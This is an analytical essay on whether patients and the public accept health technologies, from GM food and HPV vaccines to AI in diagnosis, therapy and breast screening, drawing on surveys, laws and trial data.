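Legitimacy is easier to examine as four questions: whether the people who bore the risk also benefited, whether they could decline it, who decided, and whether the people in charge disclosed their doubts.

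European shoppers in the late 1990s gained almost nothing from GM soybeans, could rarely tell which foods contained them, and had no part in approving them. The officials who reassured them had just lost credibility over mad cow disease. Americans who bought irradiated beef got safer meat, and the label let shoppers choose another package. But food companies had usually made the choice for them by not stocking it, and critics accused regulators of trying to soften the label. People who drink fluoridated water benefit from it but can't easily decline it. A council or legislature makes the decision, and researchers long ignored a book that found serious flaws in the early trials. Vaccines benefit both the children who receive them and their neighbors. Officials set the schedule, but parents can usually decline. Disclosure has varied, with the CDC quickly warning about RotaShield and the Philippine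 government promoting Dengvaxia over doctors' objections.

Poor answers to these questions don't guarantee rejection. Most Americans drink fluoridated water without having been asked about it, while irradiated beef sold badly despite fairly good answers. The questions are more useful for anticipating what people will complain about than for predicting whether the complaints will succeed.

AI-derived therapies do well on these criteria. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, the patients who risk its side effects will also be the ones who stand to get clearer skin, and they can refuse the prescription. People who ask a chatbot about a rash also do so by choice. The harder cases are the AI systems that hospitals, clinicians and insurers use on patients.

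When a hospital buys software to read scans, the hospital may save money, the seller earns money, and the patient may get a faster or better diagnosis. The patient also suffers most if the software is wrong. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a report on a March 2026 survey of 2,093 British adults, suggests that people care how these gains are divided. Half the sample chose between AI that improves care without saving money and AI that saves money without improving care, and 74% chose better care. The other half chose between saving money and freeing up clinicians' time. A smaller majority, 54%, preferred to free up time, while 24% preferred to save money.

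### Disclosure and control

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) found that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them about using AI in their care. About eight in ten want to know if AI analyzes their scans, makes a diagnosis or explains their lab results. More than half want to know even when AI only schedules an appointment.

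Few people now know whether their providers use AI. Only 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said that none had and 46% weren't sure. Hospitals and doctors' offices use AI more and more, so some of the 37% are probably mistaken. In addition, 53% said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. People rarely tell a pollster that they don't want more control, so fewer than 63% would probably use it. But patients can't refuse AI they don't know about, even at a hospital that would respect their refusal.

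British adults gave similar answers. For each of four possible uses of AI in the National Health Service (NHS), between 58% and 63% wanted to be told in advance and be able to refuse, according to King's College London.

Telling patients that a doctor uses AI puts some of them off, at least at first. In Chen and Cui's experiment, people who read that a doctor used AI were less inclined to seek that doctor's help. A hospital that wanted the highest uptake this year might therefore keep quiet, but it would risk patients finding out. The British survey suggests that disclosure may do less damage than the experiment implies. Among the 171 people who said a professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% had felt comfortable and 28% uncomfortable. Among everyone else, only 24% thought they would feel comfortable. The idea seems to bother people more than the experience, although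 the 171 may have been unusually relaxed about AI to begin with.

Under some laws, human review replaces disclosure. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Most Americans would probably want the label even on reviewed messages. In the Pew survey, 72% wanted to know even when AI only takes notes during an appointment, though doctors normally check those notes afterwards.

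### Trust in the people who use the AI

Patients seem to rely on their clinicians to decide whether an AI is fit to use. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) surveyed 275 Australians for *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*. Only 16% had high or very high trust in AI in healthcare, but 70% would use an AI-written summary of a consultation if their doctor recommended it, and 88% would be more comfortable if the doctor reviewed it first. One participant had little trust in the AI but said, "I trust healthcare providers to choose AI technology that is ethical." The sample was well educated and used AI a lot, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common these views are among Australians.

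A larger Dutch survey supports the idea more weakly than its conclusion suggests. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) asked 3,915 people how confident they were that physicians could tell AI-made content from human-made content. More confident people were more likely to think that automated decisions would make healthcare fairer. This confidence was the strongest of the five predictors of perceived fairness, but its effect was small. People one standard deviation more confident rated fairness about 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale. Familiarity with AI better predicted whether people thought automated decisions would be helpful. Westerbeek and colleagues conclude that trust in professionals matters more than trust in the technology, but they did not measure trust in the technology directly.

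People who trust their doctor also don't necessarily trust the institutions the doctor works with. In a 2023 survey cited by Understanding Patient Data (2026), a British group that studies public attitudes to the use of health records, 69% of people trusted their family doctor's practice with their data, but only 34% trusted the national government. In a Pew survey published in June 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none that companies could develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026).

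### What happened to England's patient records

England has twice tried to extend patients' trust in family doctors to a national program. In early 2014 the NHS sent leaflets about care.data, its scheme for collecting family doctors' records, to about 26 million households. Patients who did nothing would be included. The leaflet had no opt-out form, and in a BBC poll that February fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. The NHS postponed the program the same month. More than a million people asked it not to share their records, and in 2015 the body that held the data admitted it had not yet acted on about 700,000 of these requests. The government closed care.data in July 2016.

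In May 2021 the NHS announced a successor, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, due to start on July 1. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and some family doctors in east London said they would withhold their patients' records. The government postponed the start to September and then indefinitely. By that autumn about three million people, roughly one in twenty, had opted out of sharing their data beyond their own care.

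The program stopped even though about 19 people in 20 never opted out. Opposition from doctors and privacy campaigners mattered more than the number of refusals, just as pressure on a few supermarkets had mattered more than shoppers' choices in the GM case. Many people who stayed in may not have heard of the program, so their silence doesn't show that they approved.

The public was not hostile to sharing data in principle, and still isn't. In 2026 polling by Understanding Patient Data, 40% were comfortable with the use of their health data, 49% said it depended on the situation, and 11% were not comfortable. Media coverage seems to push people in both directions. Among those who had heard about a new plan for a single record for each patient, 30% said the coverage made them more likely to opt out and 37% said less likely.

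Of the four questions, care.data did worst on the second and fourth. Many patients didn't know they could decline, and the NHS did not honor every refusal. The same problems could affect AI trained on patient records. England's opt-out covers research and planning, so it would not stop a hospital from using AI to read the scan of someone who had opted out.

### Who can refuse on patients' behalf

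Legislators can refuse AI for everyone in a state. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork and similar support, but it may not talk with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Supporters of the law could point to patients in crisis who can't judge whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous. Public opinion also supports them. In the King's College London survey, 78% would trust a doctor more than AI for psychological therapy, and 5% would trust the AI more.

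The ban still has drawbacks. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot in a randomized trial of 210 adults, published in 2025. Participants with depression who used it saw their symptoms fall by about half on average. Staff monitored the conversations. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot matches a human therapist, but many people who need therapy are on a waiting list too. The Illinois law also lets them discuss their depression with a general chatbot that isn't advertised as a therapist, which may be worse than using a product designed and tested for therapy.

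Insurance laws protect patients from insurers, who gain when they refuse a claim while the patient bears the loss. AI therefore does badly here on the first question, which may be why so few Americans would let it decide claims alone. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or other qualified professional may deny or delay care as not medically necessary. Several other states, including Arizona and Texas, passed similar limits in 2025. Insurers may still use AI to approve claims, so patients lose little from these limits.

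Human review can be nominal, which weakens these laws. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims flagged by an algorithm after spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Patients opt in and answer questions about their health, and the system passes uncertain cases to a physician. It can't renew certain drugs, including those for pain and attention disorders. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system may renew drugs in that class without review. The American Medical Association objected to taking physicians out of the decision, and a routine renewal gives a doctor a chance to notice a change in the patient's health. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure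 pills because no appointment is available also faces a risk.

The pilot does fairly well on the first two questions, since the patients who use it get the benefit and can see a doctor instead. Public opinion depends on who is asked and about what. Yam and colleagues found that 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income adults, who probably have more trouble getting appointments. In Verasight's May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, 62.9% would trust only a human to adjust their medicines (*Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, 2026). Adjusting a medicine is riskier than renewing one, so the two results don't conflict.

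Clinicians can refuse more quietly, by ignoring a tool or never asking for it, and the patient may not find out. A November 2026 survey found that American patients were more comfortable than doctors with AI-driven healthcare decisions, as long as humans kept oversight (Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). Pew found that most Americans are uncomfortable with AI in their own care, but a question that promises human oversight will get more favorable answers.

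In Britain the order is reversed, with NHS staff more supportive of AI than the public. An older poll found that 76% of NHS staff supported using AI in patient care, compared with 54% of the public (Clinical Services Journal's *Majority of NHS staff support using AI in patient care*). In the 2026 King's College London survey, 29% of people who worked in the NHS opposed AI in clinical decisions, compared with 39% of those who did not. But NHS staff include managers and receptionists as well as doctors, and it is easier to support AI that helps with care than to be comfortable with AI-driven decisions. The surveys therefore don't show that doctors in general resist AI.

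Doctors have one good reason to be cautious about AI. At a 2026 meeting on who should pay when medical AI causes harm, lawyers, doctors' insurers and regulators noted that liability often falls on clinicians, who have little influence over how companies design AI systems. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which Britain's medicines regulator set up in 2025, described the discussion in its June 2026 report on the views of patients, professionals and companies. A doctor who could be sued for following an AI, and perhaps for overruling it, may prefer not to use it.

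### Do the rules block AI or make it acceptable?

One view is that rules like these repeat the European halt on GM crops, because officials restrict a product before anyone would miss it. When Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked for written evidence, 65% of industry respondents called the current rules somewhat or too restrictive, while 77% of patients and members of the public called them somewhat or too loose. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not reflect wider opinion.

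The opposing view is that people won't accept AI without rules. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that much of the hoped-for innovation can't happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate AI. The public also favours regulation. In the King's College London survey, 76% wanted official approval of AI tools used in patient care even if it slowed their adoption. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, found that workshop participants largely supported AI but considered accuracy and human oversight essential.

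These answers are weak evidence that rules would raise uptake, because people who ask for safeguards in a survey may still refuse the technology once it has them. Most of the 32 British studies the Commission reviewed asked about hypothetical situations. Europe introduced strict rules for tracing and labeling GM food, but supermarkets did not bring it back.

IVF offers better support. In 1985 a bill to ban research on human embryos won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons, but it ran out of time. A government committee had proposed allowing the research under license for the first 14 days of an embryo's development. Parliament adopted that approach in 1990 and created a regulator to oversee it, and British clinics and laboratories have worked under the system since. By then many couples had children through IVF, which also helped the research gain acceptance.

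A rule resembles the GM halt mainly when even a good product cannot satisfy it. Utah's pilot gives the AI more freedom as physicians check more of its work, and insurance laws allow AI that speeds up approvals. Illinois would not let an AI offer therapy on its own, whatever its trial results, unless legislators changed the law. But a condition that companies can meet in theory may take too long to meet in practice, as happened with the petitions for irradiated food.

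In September 2026 the Commission recommended a system close to Utah's. The regulator would first authorize new models under restrictions and close supervision, then loosen the restrictions as the models proved safe in use (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). It would keep monitoring them, patients could expect to know when AI is involved in their care, and anyone could look up a device's safety record. In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations (Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026)). If the NHS carries them out, British patients will get better answers to the second and fourth questions than most Americans do now. It is too early to say whether more of them will accept AI as a result.

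### When refusing a more accurate AI is reasonable

An AI can be more accurate than doctors on average but less accurate for some patients. Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis to 90% of patients and doctors to 85%. One patient in ten has a skin tone that was rare in the AI's training data, and for these patients the AI is right only 70% of the time. It still reaches 90% overall if it is right for about 92% of everyone else. If doctors do equally well with both groups, a patient in the smaller group is right to refuse the AI, but she can't tell this if the hospital doesn't publish results by group.

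The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose that among 100 people with a suspicious mole, the AI misses four cancers and raises four false alarms, while a doctor misses two cancers and raises ten false alarms. The AI makes fewer mistakes, eight to the doctor's twelve, but anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than three times as bad as a needless biopsy should choose the doctor. Most people probably think that.

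A patient may also care about things besides accuracy, such as keeping a company from holding her psychiatric records or hearing about a serious illness from a person. Giving up one or two percentage points of accuracy for that is reasonable. It would be much harder to defend if the gap for real patients were as wide as in Microsoft's simulated cases.

Refusing AI is often a mistake when people compare it with the wrong alternative. Polling for the Commission found that many people want AI to be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals. But most patients don't see the best professionals, and some wait months to see anyone. When the King's College London researchers described a doctor as being at the end of a long and busy shift, the share who trusted the doctor more than AI to predict strokes fell from 58% to 45%. People evidently can consider the real alternative when it is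 described to them.

Refusing a technology on behalf of others needs a stronger justification than refusing it for oneself. A patient who turns down an accurate AI bears most of the consequences herself, and she can change her mind. The four questions therefore apply to those who block a technology as well as to those who introduce it. People who can't find or afford a therapist have the most to lose from Illinois's ban on AI therapy, and they can't opt out of it.

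## How much benefit is lost, and what has restored uptake

Nobody has measured how much patients in Illinois lose when the law forbids an AI to act as their therapist. Such an estimate depends on how many people could have benefited, how much harm they would otherwise have suffered, how much the technology would have helped and how many would have used it. Multiplying these gives the realized benefit:

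realized benefit = people eligible × baseline risk × relative reduction in risk × uptake

Baseline risk is the chance of the bad outcome without the technology, and the relative reduction is the share of that risk that the technology removes. Uptake is the product of three shares:

uptake = share offered it × share of those who accept × share of those who follow through

Suppose 100,000 people each have a 2% chance of a stroke, and a pill cuts that risk by 30%. If everyone took it, it would prevent 600 strokes. If doctors offer it to 80% of them, 90% of those accept and 75% of those keep taking it, uptake is 54% and the pill prevents 324 strokes. Only one in ten of the patients offered the pill refused it, but nearly half the benefit is lost. Opinion polls mostly measure acceptance, the step with the smallest loss in this example.

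The formula fails for contagious diseases because each vaccinated person also protects others. With measles, a drop of a few percentage points in vaccination rates is enough to let outbreaks grow.

Substitutes make the loss smaller than the formula suggests, since people who vote against fluoridated water can still brush with fluoride toothpaste. Harms must also be subtracted, and for children who had never had dengue, Dengvaxia's harms outweighed its benefit. The formula also assumes that people who refuse are at average risk. If those at highest risk are the most likely to accept, as seemed to happen when RadNet sold AI mammogram review to patients, less benefit is lost.

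### Four published estimates

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to death or illness because of a ten-year delay in approving Golden Rice. That figure discounts later years at 3%; without discounting, it is about 2 million. They used a pessimistic scenario in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy years annually, or 9% of the roughly 2.3 million India was losing each year to vitamin A deficiency.

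The weakest step is Wesseler and Zilberman's assumption that India could have introduced the rice in 2002. According to *From disagreements to dialogue*, the first version contained 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids, the pigments that include beta-carotene, per gram. The second contained up to 37, so that 60 grams of uncooked rice could supply half a day's vitamin A. A person would have needed about 1.4 kilograms of the first version to get the same amount. Scientists did not publish the second version until 2005, and breeders then had to transfer the trait into local varieties, so part of the delay was ordinary development.

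Wesseler and Zilberman also put a dollar value on the opposition. A government that can wait for more information should give extra weight to harms it could not reverse. They assumed that India's government expected to learn in about ten years whether fears about the rice were justified, and thought the odds were even. On those assumptions, each dollar of feared harm counts as about $1.63, and the government must have feared at least $1.7 billion in harm to justify waiting, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. But they inferred this figure from the delay itself, so it also attributes to opposition any delay caused by slow breeding or bureaucracy.

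Opponents said that India could use vitamin A supplements instead of Golden Rice. *Cost-Effectiveness of “Golden Mustard” for Treating Vitamin A Deficiency in India* (Chow, Klein and Laxminarayan, 2010) reported that only 34% of the children India meant to reach were getting both yearly doses. Supplements left most of the need unmet, though the rice would not have reached every child either.

Tauxe (2001), a CDC epidemiologist, made a much simpler calculation for irradiated meat in *Food safety and irradiation*. He assumed that companies irradiated half of America's poultry, ground beef, pork and processed meat, and that these four kinds of meat caused half of all infections with five dangerous germs. Irradiation would then prevent a quarter of those infections, or about 880,000 illnesses, 8,500 hospital stays and 352 deaths a year.

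The share of infections that come from meat is the least certain number in Tauxe's estimate. Zlotnick, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Foodborne Disease Outbreaks Linked to Foods Eligible for Irradiation, United States, 2009–2020*, linked 155 of 482 outbreaks (32%) to foods that companies may legally irradiate. Using 32% in place of 50% cuts the estimate to about 570,000 illnesses. But outbreaks are an imperfect guide, because most food poisoning cases are not part of a recognized outbreak. Tauxe's scenario also requires far more irradiation than the country has ever had. Americans eat about 97 million pounds of irradiated food a year, according to *Evaluating Factors Explaining U.S. Consumers' Behavioral Intentions toward Irradiated Ground Beef*, which is less than a third of a pound each.

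Choi and Simon (2025), in *Projected Outcomes of Removing Fluoride From US Public Water Systems*, simulated 10,000 children who matched the US population in age, income and access to fluoridated water. They estimated that ending fluoridation nationwide would cause 25.4 million more decayed teeth and cost $9.8 billion over five years. If fluoridation helps only the children who drink tap water, the figures fall to 20.4 million teeth and $7.7 billion.

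Both results depend on the assumption that fluoridation prevents 25% of decay. When Choi and Simon assumed 7.5%, the cost fell to about $2.1 billion. Their main estimate works out to nearly 0.8 of a decayed tooth for each child who now has well-fluoridated water, while the Cochrane reviewers found a difference of about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth per child in modern studies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Choi and Simon counted all teeth over five years, but the gap suggests that the real loss would be well below $9.8 billion.

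Choi and Simon left out any effect on IQ. Osmunson and Cole (2024), in *Community Water Fluoridation a Cost–Benefit–Risk Consideration*, included one and concluded that fluoridation costs each person $556 a year. Of that, $438 is lost earnings from presumed harm to IQ, a harm that the large American studies of childhood exposure did not find. Anyone who believes fluoridation lowers IQ will see ending it as a gain.

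*Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* (Simms and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effect of Japan's suspension of its HPV vaccine recommendation, using a detailed model of infection, vaccination, screening and treatment. If about 70% of girls had continued to get the vaccine from 2013 to 2019, women born between 1994 and 2007 would have an estimated 24,600 to 27,300 fewer cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 fewer deaths from it over their lifetimes. A simpler model in the same article gave slightly higher numbers.

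This is the best founded of the four estimates, because Japan had already reached 70% uptake. It is still uncertain, because most of the deaths would come decades from now and better screening or later vaccination could prevent some of them. Later vaccination has had limited success so far. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void* reports rising infection with the high-risk HPV types 16 and 18 among women affected by the suspension, and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21.

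People in these four cases lost the benefit mostly because nobody offered it to them. Indian farmers could not plant the rice, few shops sold the meat, a national fluoride ban would remove the option for residents, and Japanese families stopped getting invitations (though many were also frightened). A forecast for AI-enabled medicine based only on how many patients say they would refuse it could miss most of the lost benefit.

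### A worked example from breast screening

AI-supported breast screening has stronger evidence behind it than most medical uses of AI, because Swedish researchers tested it in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. In both groups, radiologists decided whether to call a woman back.

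Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. The rest were interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. False alarms were equally rare in both groups.

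If every woman invited to screening attended, AI would therefore find 670 more of every 10,000 cancers among them. The table shows how that gain changes when women or radiologists avoid the AI.

| What happens | Cancers found per 10,000 | Gain over standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every woman has AI-supported reading | 8,050 | 670 |
| 0.5% of women choose standard reading | 8,047 | 667 |
| 20% of women choose standard reading | 7,916 | 536 |
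| Radiologists use the AI for only 56% of women | 7,755 | 375 |
| 5% of women stay away because of the AI | 7,648 | 268 |
| 8.3% of women stay away | 7,380 | 0 |
| 20% of women stay away | 6,440 | −940 |

The gain from AI remains when a fifth of women choose standard reading but disappears when a twelfth skip screening, because women who choose standard reading lose only the AI's extra accuracy, while the others miss screening altogether.

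The 56% comes from Germany, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that they used it for 260,739 of 463,094 women and found 17.6% more cancers per woman screened with it than without it. If Swedish radiologists were equally selective, more of AI's benefit would be lost than if a fifth of patients refused it.

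Sweden's gain may also be larger than other countries should expect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares it with two other prospective studies. In one, replacing a radiologist with AI increased cancer detection by 4%, and in the other, from Korea, AI support increased it by 14%. A 4% fall in attendance would cancel a 4% gain.

Finding more cancers also does not necessarily prevent deaths. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to the same review. But Gommers and colleagues report that interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women would therefore have surfaced after the study ended, or never.

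Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused trouble, and it can lead to needless surgery. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues raised this concern in an earlier report on the same trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, because the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the standard group. Only longer follow-up can show whether AI saves lives.

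### How many women object

The Swedish researchers mentioned the trial in screening invitations and let women opt out when they came for their mammogram. Of the 80,160 women who had come by July 2022, 127 opted out, about one in 630. In a Scottish study of AI reading, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Refusals at these rates would leave between one and four of the 670 extra cancers undetected.

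Both figures leave out women who never came for screening. The 127 would not include a Swedish woman who ignored her invitation because she disliked the idea of AI, and the table shows that such women matter most to how much benefit is lost.

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, tried to predict attendance with a choice experiment. They asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical programs, which differed in what the AI did, how accurate it was, who owned it, whose data had trained it, how the program used women's data and how long results took. From these choices, Pearce and colleagues calculated a weight for each feature. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI had a weight of −0.30 and each day of waiting −0.03, so participants would accept the replacement if their results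 came ten days sooner. They would accept AI alone only if results came 39 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is 14 days.

Among people who had attended screening before, Pearce and colleagues predicted 5.3% lower attendance if AI replaced one radiologist than if it assisted two. They predicted 21.9% lower attendance if a program introduced AI at its current accuracy than if it waited until AI outperformed every radiologist. A 5.3% fall would leave some of the Swedish gain, but a 21.9% fall would turn it into a large loss. Both figures compare one AI program with another, so neither measures how many women would leave if a program without AI introduced it.

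Answers about hypothetical programs probably also exaggerate refusal. In the Australian experiment, 12% of participants said they would not attend screening under any of the programs they chose. About a third of participants had never had breast screening, so some of them might not have attended anyway.

A British trial could soon provide the missing figure. The University of Warwick's *Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH)* describes plans to include 660,000 women at 30 centers. Women will learn of the study from their invitation letters and may opt out of AI reading. Comparing attendance at those centers before and after the letters change would show roughly how many women stay away because of AI.

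### What restored HPV vaccination

HPV vaccine uptake recovered in Ireland and Denmark after scares much like Japan's. In Ireland, about 87% of eligible girls received the vaccine in the 2014–15 school year. A parents' group then blamed the vaccine for lasting illness in their daughters, television and social media spread the stories, and uptake fell to about 50% in 2016–17. The health service kept recommending the vaccine. In 2017 it formed an alliance with doctors, cancer charities and women's groups, trained the staff who talked to parents, and answered questions online.

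Laura Brennan, a young woman with incurable cervical cancer, also offered to help and became the best-known face of the campaign before she died in 2019. By 2018–19, uptake had risen to about 70%, recovering roughly half of the earlier drop.

HPV vaccine uptake in Denmark fell from about 90% of girls to roughly 40% after a 2015 television documentary about girls who had fallen ill. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the reported illnesses and found no evidence that the vaccine caused them, but the decline continued. In 2017 the Danish health authority, the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association began a campaign aimed mainly at mothers, much of it on Facebook, where staff replied to parents' comments. About twice as many girls started the vaccine in 2017 as in 2016, and coverage among later age groups returned to above 80%.

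Neither Ireland nor Denmark had a comparison group, and some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the stories faded. But uptake in Japan stayed near zero for years after its scare, which makes it less likely that fading alone explains the other two recoveries. Ireland and Denmark also kept offering girls the vaccine in the usual way, so a parent who changed her mind had little else to do to get her daughter vaccinated.

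Correcting a false claim is not always enough. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2014) randomly gave 1,759 American parents one of four messages in favor of the MMR vaccine, or a message on another subject. None of the four made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. One explained that research had found no link between the vaccine and autism. It reduced belief in the link, but among the parents who liked vaccines least, it also reduced the share who said they were very likely to vaccinate from 70% to 45%. These parents may have defended their position by thinking of other objections. Because the study measured intentions and later attempts to reproduce this backfire have had mixed results, it is a reason to test messages before using them, not to stay silent.

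### What the remedies would cost for AI

Patients often want human oversight of AI. In a survey of 1,534 breast clinic patients reported in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 61% agreed to have a radiologist and AI read their mammogram, but 67% rejected AI alone. Two-thirds wanted a radiologist's review even if AI proved more accurate. Experiments have had mixed results on whether a doctor's involvement eliminates resistance to AI, but removing the doctor clearly increases it.

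That review takes a lot of time. In the Swedish trial, the software gave 30,464 mammograms a score of 7 or lower. Radiologists read all of them and found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, each cancer took about 100 hours to find. The six women would think that time well spent, but radiologists are scarce in many countries and might find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere.

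Oversight can also reduce accuracy when clinicians override a better AI. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, so the doctors with access to it must have often ignored it or used it poorly. Hospitals could limit this loss by requiring review only where clinicians correct more errors than they introduce.

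Disclosure of AI use, which some laws already require, put people off in Chen and Cui's experiment, but it seems to deter few people when it comes with a reason. Swedish women learned what the AI was for and could decline it, and almost all accepted. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives patients a claim they can weigh, that the software is as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer.

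Letting women opt out of AI takes more of radiologists' time. In the Swedish trial, radiologists did about 1.16 readings per woman with AI and 2.08 without it. If a fifth of women chose standard reading, AI would reduce readings by about 35% instead of 44%. Some women would also choose standard reading, which is less accurate, without much thought.

The choice is still worth offering if it keeps even a few women from skipping screening. Standard reading finds 73.8% of cancers, so a woman with cancer who attends only because she can avoid the AI has a 73.8% chance of having it found, instead of none. If she would have accepted the AI but opts out, her chance falls by 6.7 percentage points. Offering the choice therefore increases the number of cancers found as long as fewer than 11 women opt out needlessly for each one it keeps in the program. That limit would be lower for an AI that outperformed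 doctors by more.

A visible benefit is harder to provide, because a woman with a clear mammogram can't tell who read it. She would notice faster results, which the Australian participants valued, but a hospital that cut its radiologists' hours by the full 44% would have no time left to deliver them. Hospitals could also advertise that AI found more cancers in the Swedish trial. Claiming that it saves lives would go beyond the evidence, and a later retraction could damage trust in better-supported uses of AI.

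Prompt reporting of harm helped to contain the damage from RotaShield, while the late warning about Dengvaxia hurt other vaccines. But prompt reporting also produces false alarms, because some patients will get worse for unrelated reasons after using an AI, and it's impossible to tell from early reports which patients the AI harmed. Ireland and Denmark kept recommending vaccines while they investigated similar reports. A hospital could do the same with AI by publishing reports as they arrive and setting in advance the error rate at which it would switch the system off.

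AI also needs a check that vaccines don't, because a company can change its software after the trial. The Swedish researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms to test new versions of the software, which could show that a version is worse before it is used on patients.
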